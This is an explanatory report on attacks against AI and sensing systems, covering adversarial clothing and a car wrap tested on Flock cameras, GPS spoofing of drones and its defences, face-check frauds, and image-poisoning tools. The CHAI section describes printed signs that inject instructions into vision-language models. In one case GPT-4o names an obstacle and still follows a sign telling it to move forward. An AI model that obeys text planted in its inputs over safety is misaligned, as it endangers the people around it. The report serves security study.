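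Swearingen tested the patterns on eleven models. *DarkCogswell* (2026), an article on the amateur-radio site hamradio.my, lists five that look for people, four that look for faces and two that compare faces. He told Fast Company that he had beaten every model he tested, but that he was still searching for one pattern that works on many at once. If a camera system runs several models and a pattern beats only one of them, the others can still find the wearer. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) took his success against all eleven to mean that the patterns also fool police body cameras and devices running Clearview AI, a face-recognition service, but his tests don't show that.

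One of the eleven detectors matters more than the rest because it came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera, apparently one made by Flock Safety, an American company whose licence plate readers are used in thousands of communities. Swearingen could therefore work with the camera's own model instead of guessing which other model might resemble it. In simulation, patterns that covered the whole garment hid the wearer from this detector in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%. That figure is provisional because it comes second-hand from hamradio.my.

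The project's scoring has a useful control. Any garment that covers the body may hide some of the shape a detector looks for, so Swearingen also tests a plain black garment of exactly the same size and subtracts its result:

score = success rate of the pattern − success rate of plain black

If plain black fools a detector 10% of the time and the pattern 65%, the pattern itself accounts for 55 percentage points. The plain-colour effect can be large. On one version of Faster R-CNN, one of Wu and colleagues' patterns cut the average precision for people from 78.7 to 21.1, but a plain grey patch cut it to 45.9, which is more than half of that drop.

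The 61.7% appears to be how often the patterned garment hid its wearer, before subtracting how often the black garment did, and hamradio.my doesn't give the rate for the black garment. The pattern added about 42 percentage points if that rate was 20%, but only about 12 if it was 50%.

Swearingen also scores each pattern on people whose pictures weren't used to design it. This matters in such a large search because some patterns will succeed by luck. If each of the 31.7 million tests tried a new, useless pattern and one in a million fooled the detector by chance, the search would produce about 32 false successes. Testing those patterns on new people would expose most of them, but it wouldn't show whether a pattern still works on real cloth in front of a real camera. In June 2026, most of Swearingen's work was still in simulation.

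### The wrapped Toyota

The first public test used a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of Swearingen's patterns. He and the car channel Donut Media drove it past a Flock camera, then presented the car in August 2026 at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot quoted him as saying, "We proved it was effective." According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the Yaris but didn't classify it as a car. The article also noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

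The video came out around the start of September, and the results were more mixed. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* describes three stages. With no wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says it doesn't save a photo when its confidence is below 75%, so to prevent that, the wrap had to lower the figure by about 15 points or more. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well.

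Carscoops explains that Flock's cameras use more than a car's general shape, including details such as the wheels and the heat signature. A wrap on the bodywork leaves the wheels and windows unchanged, so a detector can still use them. Heat explains the result less well, because the camera stopped triggering when the windows were covered, which left the wheels bare and presumably did little to the engine's heat. In that run, at least, wheels and heat alone weren't enough to trigger the camera.

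The published account mentions no control equivalent to the black garment. To separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the car, the team would also have had to drive past with plain vinyl over the bodywork and windows. Without that comparison, it is possible that most of the effect came from hiding the windows.

The wrap is an impractical way to avoid surveillance. It is expensive and slow to apply, and the driver can't see out of the covered windows. It also makes the car very easy for people to spot. Such a distinctive appearance is a particular problem with Flock, which says its system can identify a vehicle by its make, colour, decals and other visible details. If the wrap fails even once, the police have a much more distinctive car to look for than an ordinary Yaris.

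### Stickers on number plates

Benn Jordan, a journalist, has shown a less conspicuous method, a clear sticker for number plates that people can read through but that is meant to disrupt plate-reading software. The software has to find the plate in the picture and then read its characters, and a pattern can interfere with either step. DeFlockILM, a group campaigning against Flock cameras in Wilmington, North Carolina, presents Jordan's work as evidence of the limits of automated surveillance in *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026).

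"Blinds" is too strong a word if the system can still recognise the car by its make, model and colour. It is also hard to judge how well the sticker works without knowing how often the cameras misread ordinary plates. Jalopnik cites a report from Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. If accuracy is anywhere near that low, a few misreadings of a plate with a sticker are weak evidence that the sticker works.

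The sticker could also cause legal trouble. Florida, for example, has a law on devices that obscure plates. Gizmodo reports that older methods such as reflective sprays and plate covers are still the most common suggestions in privacy forums and are almost always illegal.

### Patterned clothing as a product and as protest

People are willing to pay for patterned clothing. Swearingen asked for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and by 4 September 2026 he had $194,103 from 1,138 backers, according to rawveg. That is an average of about $170 each, for products such as a T-shirt, a hoodie or a neck gaiter. Others have sold such clothing for years. The Italian company Cap_able sells patterned knitwear, which its founder, Rachele Didero, described in The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe* as clothing with a function beyond fashion.

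A reviewer for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tested several of these products on a popular home security camera that sends an alert when it detects a person. All the garments from two sellers, Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing, prevented the alert. The same garments failed against a second program, which looks for the positions of a person's limbs. A pair of glasses designed to block infrared light didn't prevent the alert, but stopped the reviewer's iPhone from recognising its owner. This was a very small test, with one person walking past one camera. Prices ranged from $8 for a mask to $770 for Cap_able's most expensive garment.

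Sellers and journalists often describe such clothes as protection against face recognition, which differs from person detection. A shirt covers much of the body, which a person detector is built to find, but it leaves the face bare. Swearingen says some of his patterns stop software from detecting the face, though it still detects the person. A shirt tested on one task may not work on the other.

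In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the clothes a cool idea but worries that they are mostly "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He argues that nobody has reason to trust the products without serious testing, and that even a tested pattern may stop working when the software changes. He was writing about the market in general, the day before Swearingen presented noRecognition at Def Con.

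Niederhut's shirt supports Schneier's second argument, because its effectiveness fell from 89% against one version of a detector to zero against another. noRecognition tries to address this problem by keeping its strongest patterns off the internet, so that camera companies can't train their models on them. It also plans to generate a separate pattern for each garment. Both measures may keep the patterns working longer, but they make Schneier's first objection harder to meet. Outsiders can't test patterns they don't have, and a good result for one customer's hoodie is weak evidence that the next customer's will work.

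Some defenders of the clothes accept that they may not work. Schneier quotes a commentator, Bell, who agrees that nobody has properly tested the products but calls fashion "a visible sign of resistance". The artist Simon Weckert told 404 Media that he designed a patterned shirt after police installed cameras with object recognition at Kottbusser Tor, a busy subway stop in Berlin. He stresses that the shirt is an art project, according to Laughing Squid's *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*. According to the Mozilla Foundation review, many advocates see raising awareness as a central purpose.

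This is a reasonable defence of a shirt bought as a statement, because wearing a conspicuous pattern can make a point whether or not it fools a camera. It doesn't help someone who goes to a protest believing that the shirt will hide them from cameras. Swearingen wants to sell to people who need to be hidden. He told Wilmore that his ideal product is a scarf so ordinary that someone sitting next to the wearer wouldn't notice it, and such a scarf is worth buying only if it fools cameras.

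## How are drones misled by false GPS signals, and is that an attack on AI?

If somebody sends false radio signals to a drone's satellite receiver, the drone may fly to the wrong place while every part of it works as designed. This can happen without any weakness in a learned model, whereas a patterned shirt that hides its wearer from a camera exploits such a weakness.

### How a receiver finds its position

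GPS is the American satellite navigation system, one of several known together as GNSS. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time it sent the signal. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The signal takes about 0.07 seconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres or more to the receiver, and an error of one microsecond in that time puts the distance off by about 300 metres.

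The satellites carry atomic clocks, but a drone's receiver has a cheap clock that is always slightly wrong. The distance it measures to satellite i is therefore

ρᵢ = ‖x − sᵢ‖ + c · b

Here x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the position of satellite i, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. The three coordinates of x and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

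A straight road with a transmitter at each end shows the effect of a false delay. The road is 10 km long, and a car is 4 km from the western end. If the car's clock is right, its receiver measures distances of 4 km and 6 km, which add up to the length of the road. If the western signal arrives a microsecond late, the receiver measures 4.3 km and 6 km, a total that is 300 metres too long. It treats the excess as a clock error, takes 150 metres off each distance and puts the car at 4.15 km. If both signals arrive a microsecond late, the correction removes the whole error, and the position is right although the clock is wrong. To move a receiver's position, a forger needs signals with different delays that are still consistent with a single position.

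By the time satellite signals reach the ground, they are fainter than the background noise in the receiver. The receiver can pick them out only because it has a copy of the code that each satellite repeats. A nearby transmitter can easily drown them out, which is called jamming. Spoofing means imitating the signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. Military signals are encrypted, but the codes of civil signals are public, so any company can build a receiver and anyone can copy the signals. The US Government Accountability Office, in a report quoted by the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, attributed the vulnerability of civil GPS to this openness and the lack of encryption.

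A drone can usually detect when jamming has blocked its GPS signal, and it can then hover, land or switch to other sensors. A spoofed receiver, however, keeps reporting a position, with no obvious sign that it is false.

### The test at White Sands

In December 2011 Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed its control link and then spoofed its GPS. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the claims highly questionable, since the drone should have been using encrypted GPS signals. But the incident raised the question of how hard it would be to spoof a drone that relied on civil GPS.

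Their group at the University of Texas, led by Todd Humphreys, tested this on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They targeted the university's own Hornet Mini, a helicopter-like drone weighing about 10 pounds, similar to those police forces used. It hovered at about 60 feet while the researchers transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

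A hovering autopilot moves the drone until its estimated position matches the position it was told to hold. If the estimate is wrong, the drone ends up wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction:

true position = commanded position − error in the estimate

If a drone's GPS receiver reports a position 10 metres too far east, the drone flies 10 metres west to compensate. At White Sands, the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot made it descend.

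The drone took its height from an altimeter, not GPS. However, its navigation software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and the false speed was enough to bring the drone down. A second sensor gives less protection if the software still lets the false signal influence the result.

The University of Texas at Austin announced the test, in *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, as the first unequivocal demonstration that spoofing could commandeer a drone. But Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone spin out of control and crash, and hard to steer it. Once the false signals had cut the autopilot off from its true position, the person sending them had to do the autopilot's work, and needed to know the drone's real position to within metres. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting away. The Accountability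 Office therefore oversimplifies when it says that a drone is under the spoofer's control once the false signal overpowers the real one.

The researchers say they tested the Hornet Mini as sold. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the early tests as the takeover of an "unprotected" drone in ideal conditions. Both descriptions can be true, because in 2012 a buyer would not have expected a drone to come with protection against spoofing.

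Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) worked out the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's estimates of its own position and speed. They separately studied, mostly in simulation, what the spoofer can then do with the aircraft. They found that a captured drone could end up far from its flight plan without raising an alarm. In their field test, they achieved capture and "rudimentary control" before the navigation errors became unrecoverable and the drone crashed.

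Consumer drones have more sensors than the Hornet Mini had, including cameras. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* describes closed-chamber tests of what it takes to control popular DJI and Autel models completely through GPS alone without crashing them. The researchers had to look for strategies specific to each drone as well as general ones, so an attacker can't assume that practice on one model will carry over to another.

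### What it costs

The spoofing hardware was a small part of the project's cost. According to The Daily Texan's *UT research team developed software to hack into GPS-enabled devices* (2012), the budget was about $100,000, of which $80,000 went to the drone and its pilot and $2,000 to off-the-shelf spoofing hardware. A press account quoted by the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory says the device cost about $1,000 but its software took four years to develop.

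In 2012 Shepard and colleagues thought such a device was beyond "the average anonymous hacker". They estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build one from scratch with a year of dedicated work, and that a jammer would be orders of magnitude easier to build. They were more worried about crude spoofing, which can't steer a drone smoothly but can confuse its navigation.

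Crude spoofing soon became available to amateurs. A presenter at a hackers' convention in August 2015 explained how to build a GPS spoofer and sold kits for about $300, according to *U.S. Official Says Cartels Jamming GPS on Southern Border* (2025) by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS. Also in 2015, two researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 used false signals to defeat a DJI drone's geofence, the software limit that keeps it out of forbidden areas. A drone's own pilot may well have the most to gain from defeating the geofence.

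By 2016 players of the phone game Pokémon Go were also faking their locations. Some used a radio transmitter, and others used only an app. The app gives the game a false position in place of the GPS receiver's output, so this is an injection attack rather than GPS spoofing.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, studied car navigation, where a crude false position is easy to notice. A driver told to turn left where there is no left turn soon stops trusting the device. They therefore looked for false positions that would produce directions matching the real streets, so that the driver would follow them to the wrong destination. The security company Sophos described this as the first demonstration that spoofing could send road users to specific wrong places. Paganini (2018), in *Researchers show how to manipulate road navigation systems with low-cost devices*,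 stresses how cheap the equipment was. The clever part was choosing the route, which takes a street map and an algorithm. Once somebody has written the algorithm, others can reuse it.

*Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), from Humphreys's University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, says that free tools and techniques make the oldest civil signal simple to jam and spoof. In 2012, the laboratory's members saw skill as a much greater barrier. An amateur still can't necessarily steer a drone, because that depends on tracking the aircraft and predicting how its autopilot will react.

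### Smugglers, cartels and governments

The best-known claim of non-state spoofing dates from 16 December 2015. Timothy Bennett, a programme manager at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Defense One (*DHS*, 2015) that traffickers on the Mexican border were putting money into spoofing and jamming GPS. He said this made the drones' coordinates unreliable, which hindered efforts to map drug routes. DHS could not say how often this happened.

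A month later, DHS said that the statement was an error and that nobody had spoofed the drones, according to the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation. The foundation's report is fairly credible because the foundation has an interest in stressing threats to GPS, and the withdrawal weakens its case. Defense One's article carries no correction, and the claim still circulates. Small Wars Journal's *Mexican Cartel Strategic Note No. 18* states as fact that drug cartels have been spoofing drones.

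Officials then said nothing publicly on the subject for almost ten years. At a navigation conference in September 2025, Christopher Erickson, a US Air Force official responsible for navigation and spectrum, said that GPS jamming along the border was becoming more frequent. Location Business News' *U.S. Official Says Cartels Jamming GPS on Southern Border* (2025) quotes him as calling it "very purposeful interference" connected with cartels moving things across the border. His quoted remarks are about jamming, not spoofing, and don't mention drones. The foundation's president, Dana Goward, told the same outlet that the cartels wanted to distract and delay Border Patrol drones. There is therefore reasonable evidence that cartels jam GPS, but DHS reportedly retracted the only official statement that they spoofed drones.

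Jamming is enough for most criminals, who usually need a GPS receiver to fail rather than show a false position. Thieves in Mexico have used jammers when stealing cargo trucks. Jamming can also affect systems well beyond its target. In 2012, a truck driver with a jammer accidentally interfered with Newark airport in New Jersey.

News reports from 2026 describe the cartels mainly as drone users. *Los cárteles usan drones comerciales para vigilar a agentes fronterizos* (El Imparcial, 2026) reports that the United States had detected more than 30,000 suspicious flights at the border that year, and that cartels use commercial drones to watch agents and try to smuggle drugs. *Before Tijuana, there was El Paso* (Corpi, 2026) reports that Mexico has sent 800 soldiers and anti-drone equipment to the border. In October, *Fiber-optic drones seized in Sinaloa raise concerns in Mexico* (Corpi, 2026)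 described cartel aircraft that get around electronic defences. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam, and a pilot who steers by the video doesn't need GPS. On this part of the border, much of the interference with drones comes from the state.

Governments also account for the largest incidents. Radio interference affected almost 123,000 flights, according to a report by six European countries summarised in the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025). Much of the interference was in Russian airspace, and observers have generally attributed it to Russia. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation's *U.S. and Venezuela Jam Caribbean GPS Signals to Thwart Attacks* (2025) describes two governments jamming the same region. In March 2026, conflict in the Middle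 East disrupted the navigation of about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. Some of this interference is lawful where it happens. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation's *Law Allows U.S. DHS to Jam, Spoof Drones* (2019) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has legal authority to disrupt or seize control of drones. These incidents provide little evidence of what a smuggler with a cheap kit can do.

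### Why a false signal is not an attack on AI

One way to classify an attack is to ask whether it would still work if the machine had no learned model. A patterned shirt does nothing to a camera that only records. False GPS signals, however, brought down the Hornet Mini, whose navigation software combined its sensor readings with a Kalman filter, a standard formula from 1960 that weights each reading by its expected accuracy and involves no training. The receiver measured the arrival times and did the arithmetic correctly, but the signals were false.

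The AI attack toolkits don't help with GPS spoofing, because a GPS receiver has no learned model to attack. Spoofing requires radio equipment and knowledge of satellite signals.

A false position can make an AI system decide badly. For example, a delivery drone with a learned route planner might choose a sensible route from the wrong starting point. This is an attack on an AI system in the broad sense that the system includes AI and has failed. By that standard, so is cutting the power cable to a data centre. The broad definition is reasonable for an operator listing everything that could go wrong with a drone, but misleading as a measure of how dangerous adversarial machine learning has become, because it adds thousands of jammed flights to an otherwise small count.

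### Defences against false signals

DSIAC (2020), a US Defense Department information centre, groups the technical defences into authentication, antennas, checks inside the receiver and comparison with outside sources. It advises combining several, because none is enough alone.

A satellite can authenticate its messages by adding a digital signature that a forger can't produce. Galileo, the European satellite system, does this in a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellite sends a short code computed with a secret key and reveals the key a little later. The receiver then uses the key to check that the code matches the message. By that time, the key is too old to use for a forgery.

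Authentication proves where the message came from, but not that the signal travelled straight to the receiver. Someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them late can still shift the position the receiver calculates, because the message is authentic and only its arrival time is false. The proposals for GPS that Shepard and colleagues discussed in 2012 also left five minutes between checks of each signal, in which a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 3 km. Authentication does not prevent jamming, and it works only if the receiver supports it. Humphreys said in March 2026 that the GPS receivers built into aircraft can process only the original civil signal, so they cannot use a signature on any other signal.

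**Antennas and receiver checks.** Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a forger usually has one transmitter on the ground. A receiver with several antennas can measure each signal's direction and reject those that come from the wrong direction. The antennas also help against jamming, but they add weight and cost. Bennett gave the example of a 25-pound drone carrying another five pounds of equipment, which reduces its payload or flying time.

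Checks inside the receiver add little weight to a drone. A sudden rise in radio power may reveal a jammer or a crude spoofer, although a weaker false signal can go undetected. The receiver can also look for distortion where the real and false signals overlap, but reflections from buildings cause similar distortion, especially when the receiver is moving.

**Inertial sensors.** These measure acceleration and rotation, from which a drone can calculate its movement without any radio signal. If GPS reports a jump of 300 metres and the inertial sensors report no movement, the drone can reject the jump. But the calculation adds up small errors. A constant error a in the measured acceleration gives a position error of

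½ · a · t²

after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by 18 metres after a minute and by 1,800 metres after ten. The inertial sensors can therefore catch a sudden false move, but they can't easily distinguish a slow one from their own drift.

Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir, in *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, found that false GPS signals can hide a car's real route even when someone monitors both GPS and the car's inertial sensors. Inertial sensors should be more useful in a car, because it has to stay on the road and a false route must have plausible turns. But this constraint can also help the attacker, because streets in many cities form a regular pattern and the turns on one route often match those on another. Their algorithm finds places that a vehicle could drive to without raising an alarm, while the false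 signals show it on the expected route.

Cost has held back these protections. Michael Buscher, whose company sold a hardened drone to police forces, told Defense One that other makers asked about his encryption and then found it too expensive. He also said police departments came to him with federal grants of $25,000, when the cameras alone on his drones started at $120,000. He was promoting his own product, but his general point about cost is plausible. Shepard and colleagues wanted the government to require spoof-resistant navigation only for non-recreational civil drones over 18 pounds, which would have exempted the drone they brought down.

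**Visual navigation.** A drone can also compare what its camera sees with a stored map, or follow features on the ground to measure its own movement. Radio signals can't interfere with the picture. However, the camera sees few usable features in fog, in darkness or over open water, while GPS works in all weather, as Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* points out. A camera also can't replace GPS as a clock. In the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *GNSS Interference Spills Into Civilian Aviation* (2025), Humphreys says that nobody has found a replacement for GPS that is cheap, available worldwide and accurate in timing without sharing GPS's weaknesses.

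### When the drone relies on its camera

Relying more on a camera makes a drone less vulnerable to false radio signals but more dependent on how its software interprets the images. If that software is a learned model, the drone also becomes vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Printed patterns have not worked especially well when viewed from the air. For instance, the vehicle-roof decals by Shrestha and colleagues never worked in their small test on toy vehicles. An attack that uses plain writing has been stronger so far.

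Some experimental drones use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and answers in text. An operator can describe a car in ordinary words and have the drone look for it, or ask which of two roofs is safer for an emergency landing. The model can also read writing in the picture and may treat it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this form of prompt injection by checking whether a written sign in the camera's view could control the model's decision.

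Their software searched for signs whose wording and appearance worked across many pictures of a scene, because an attacker can't know which picture the drone will take. The software needed only the model's answers. They tested the signs on GPT-4o, a commercial model released in 2024, and on InternVL, a smaller one that anyone can download. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on pictures the search had not used.

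| Task | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing site | GPT-4o | 0% | 71% |
| Choosing a landing site | InternVL | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a described car from the air | GPT-4o | 0% | 91% |
| Finding a described car from the air | InternVL | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33% | 51% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, and in the driving task the sign raised its rate of wrong answers by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was more reliable than InternVL without a sign but easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading, so improving a model's ability to read may make it more vulnerable.

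A hastily written sign would probably do much worse than an optimised one. When the researchers kept good wording but gave the sign a plain appearance, its success in the landing task with GPT-4o fell from 73% to 26% on the pictures used in the search. With poorly chosen wording, it was 6% even when they optimised the appearance. Signs tailored to a single picture worked 84% of the time on that picture but only 48% on new ones. Designers of printed patches face the same trade-off, so they optimise over many distances and angles.

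The drone results come from still pictures and a flight simulator, and the researchers did not fly a real drone past a real sign. In the simulator, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the dangerous one in 92% of runs with a sign. All the runs replayed the same flight path, so they don't show how well the sign would work on a drone approaching from another direction. For a physical test, the researchers parked a vehicle in front of a small robot car and put printed signs on or beside the vehicle. GPT-4o gave the unsafe command in 88% to 93% of pictures with a sign and 4% without. InternVL gave it in 42% to 54% of pictures with a sign and 17% without.

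In one of these tests, GPT-4o wrote that the car might hit something if it moved forward, then gave the sign as a reason to go ahead. The camera had taken a good picture and the model had identified the obstacle. The model failed because it gave the sign more weight than the risk of a collision, which makes this an attack on AI in the strict sense. The sign would not have affected a drone without a language model.

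The attack still has practical limits. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the drone's task and the operator's standing instructions to the model, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. To mislead a search, for example, the attacker has to know what the drone is looking for. People nearby can also read the sign, although versions in other languages worked too, and some people would not understand those.

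However, the materials are paper and ink, and the researchers have released their code. They leave defences to future work, suggesting filters that look for instructions in images and training that teaches models to ignore them. Neither is simple, because drones often need to read text, for example to find a police car by its markings.

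## Which non-state actors have attacked AI systems, and with what tools?

Most well-documented attacks on AI systems by people outside government are frauds, usually against the face check on a phone or website. The fraudsters have mostly used stolen photographs, animation software and masks. Spammers, artists and protesters have attacked other kinds of systems. Artists are the only group known to have used computed adversarial changes in large numbers.

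### The Shanghai tax-invoice fraud

The best-known case is a tax fraud in Shanghai. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. The pair obtained high-definition photographs of other people and used an app to turn them into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. They then used altered phones to pass the videos to the government's identity check as if the phone's camera had recorded them. This gave them accounts in other people's names, which they used to issue fake tax invoices.

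This was an injection attack, because the video replaced the camera's output. The face-matching software arguably worked correctly, since each video showed the face of the person whose name was on the account. The check for a live person failed, as did whatever was meant to guarantee that the picture came from a real camera. The pair didn't need an adversarial pattern, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they used a toolkit.

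Later accounts have inflated the amount the scammers made. The South China Morning Post gives 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million) as the value of the invoices, meaning the amount of trade they claimed had taken place. The Star's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* (2021) says only that the scammers made "millions of yuan". However, Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* says they "netted" the full 500 million. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, says they collected $77 million. If the pair made 5 million yuan, for example, that would be about $760,000, a hundredth of the invoices' value.

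The catalogues also classify the case differently. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, files it under "Adversarial Example". That is defensible if the check for a live person was itself a learned model, because the pair altered photographs to fool it. But most readers would take that heading to mean computed patterns, and a count of its entries would also include this animated photograph.

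Prosecutors in Shanghai published a notice about the fraud in January 2021, which is good evidence that it happened. The technical details are less certain because the English-language news reports all rely on one article in a Chinese state newspaper, which quotes an unnamed suspect.

### Other frauds against face checks

Other criminals have fooled face checks the same way. Sixth Tone's *Scammers Busted Using Face GIFs to Steal From WeChat Accounts* (2020) reports that police in Hubei province arrested three people who had tricked children into revealing their parents' passwords for WeChat, a messaging and payment app. The three then passed the app's face check with animated images of the parents.

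Face-swapping software has since become an alternative to animating a photograph. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used such software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He may not have tried most of the people in the data before the police caught him. He stole 15,996 yuan, and a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

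The largest operation by volume was in Qingdao. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) reports that police broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 fake videos of moving faces, which fraudsters used to register accounts and run scams. That figure doesn't measure how many logins succeeded. The OECD collects news reports of AI incidents and uses software to summarise them, so the details of both cases are less reliable than those in a court document.

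Some frauds needed no software. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government staff in Wenzhou who held up printed masks of absent colleagues to clock in for them. An ordinary surveillance camera recorded them.

A New Jersey man made far more money by wearing wigs to pass an identity check than the Nanjing face swaps brought in. He obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, then took each selfie in the wig shown on the licence. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, and received at least $3.4 million. The evidence is unusually firm because a court sentenced him in 2023 to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. The software correctly matched the two faces but did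 not detect that the licence was fake. A face-recognition model hardened against adversarial examples would have made the same mistake.

### Paying someone else to pass the check

Criminals who can't animate a photograph themselves can pay someone to do it. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a man in China, named only as Zheng, who turned customers' photographs into moving faces that could be used to open bank and payment accounts. Photographs that matched a particular identity number cost about 15 to 20 yuan each. The article, from a trade site, gives few details but cites Zheng's confession.

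Services like this let one person collect the data, another make the videos and a third rob the accounts. The person robbing the accounts needs almost no technical skill, unlike someone using a toolkit.

*IOCTA 2026*, the annual cybercrime report from the EU police agency Europol, says that more accessible AI tools are lowering the barrier to entry for criminals and letting them work on a larger scale. Another Europol report, as summarised by AML Intelligence, cites research showing that criminals have defeated biometric checks with masks, synthetic fingerprints and deepfakes. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) lists opening accounts and taking out loans among the uses of face-swapping.

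Europol has come closer to discussing the toolkits once, in its 2025 IOCTA cybercrime report. According to Biometric Update's summary, *Europol IOCTA cybercrime report reveals growing use of AI models*, criminals could use "adversarial learning" to create fake fingerprints that get past security checks. The summary gives no case of anyone doing this, so the claim is better read as a warning than as evidence of an attack.

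*MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an ATLAS case study in which people working for iProov, a company that sells biometric checks, used widely available software to complete an identity check under a false name. They did this in a test environment, so the case shows that the method can work on at least one system, but it doesn't show that criminals are using it.

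### Artists' tools

Far more people have probably used adversarial methods to protect their own pictures than to commit fraud. Fawkes, a free program that a University of Chicago laboratory released in 2020, makes small changes to portraits before people post them. If a company trains a face-recognition model on the altered portraits, the model learns a false version of the face and should fail to recognize the person in a normal photograph. This is data poisoning, whereas DiffProtect alters a photograph to fool a model that has already been trained. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022.

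Glaze and Nightshade, from the same university, do something similar for artwork. Glaze makes it harder for a model to pick up an artist's style, while Nightshade tries to damage what the model learns by associating the style with unrelated concepts (University of Cambridge, 2025). Together they had over 8.8 million downloads by 2025, more than four times as many as ART had by mid-2026. Artists don't need to program, find a surrogate model or choose an attack, because the software does this for them.

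But the number of downloads doesn't show how many altered pictures ended up in a training set, or whether they did any harm there. Like DiffProtect, Fawkes protects people less if unaltered photographs of them are already online.

The protection can also be removed. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detects whether a picture has been altered, estimates the pattern that the tool added, and removes it. The method recognised pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, and restored them to a form that AI companies could train on. Foerster concluded that artists who use such tools still risk having their work used without consent.

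LightShed learned what the patterns look like from publicly available examples. This is a general weakness of free protection tools, because anyone can run one on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that general-purpose image models can remove such protection without a specially built tool.

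### Traffic cones and other protests

Protesters have used simpler tools. In July 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that opposed the spread of driverless taxis, put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped and stayed where they were. The group published videos that leave little doubt the method worked.

The cone was a real object on the bonnet, so it neither spoofed nor blinded the car. The car reacted cautiously to something its designers hadn't planned for. This makes the tactic an attack on availability, and training the car's vision system on adversarial examples would not help prevent it.

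Among people who attack AI systems for political reasons, hobbyists such as Bill Swearingen, who computed patterns for clothes and a car wrap, are the closest to the research.

### What MITRE ATLAS records

ATLAS is the obvious place to look for evidence that criminals have used the toolkits. It lists obtaining ready-made attack software as a technique. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* names CleverHans, ART and Foolbox as research libraries that an attacker could repurpose for attacks.

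Since September 2025, MITRE has also rated each technique's "maturity" by the strength of the evidence (*Updates*, 2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, and a "demonstrated" one has worked in a test on a realistic system. "Realized", the highest level, means that a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident. The technique whose description names the three libraries is rated "realized".

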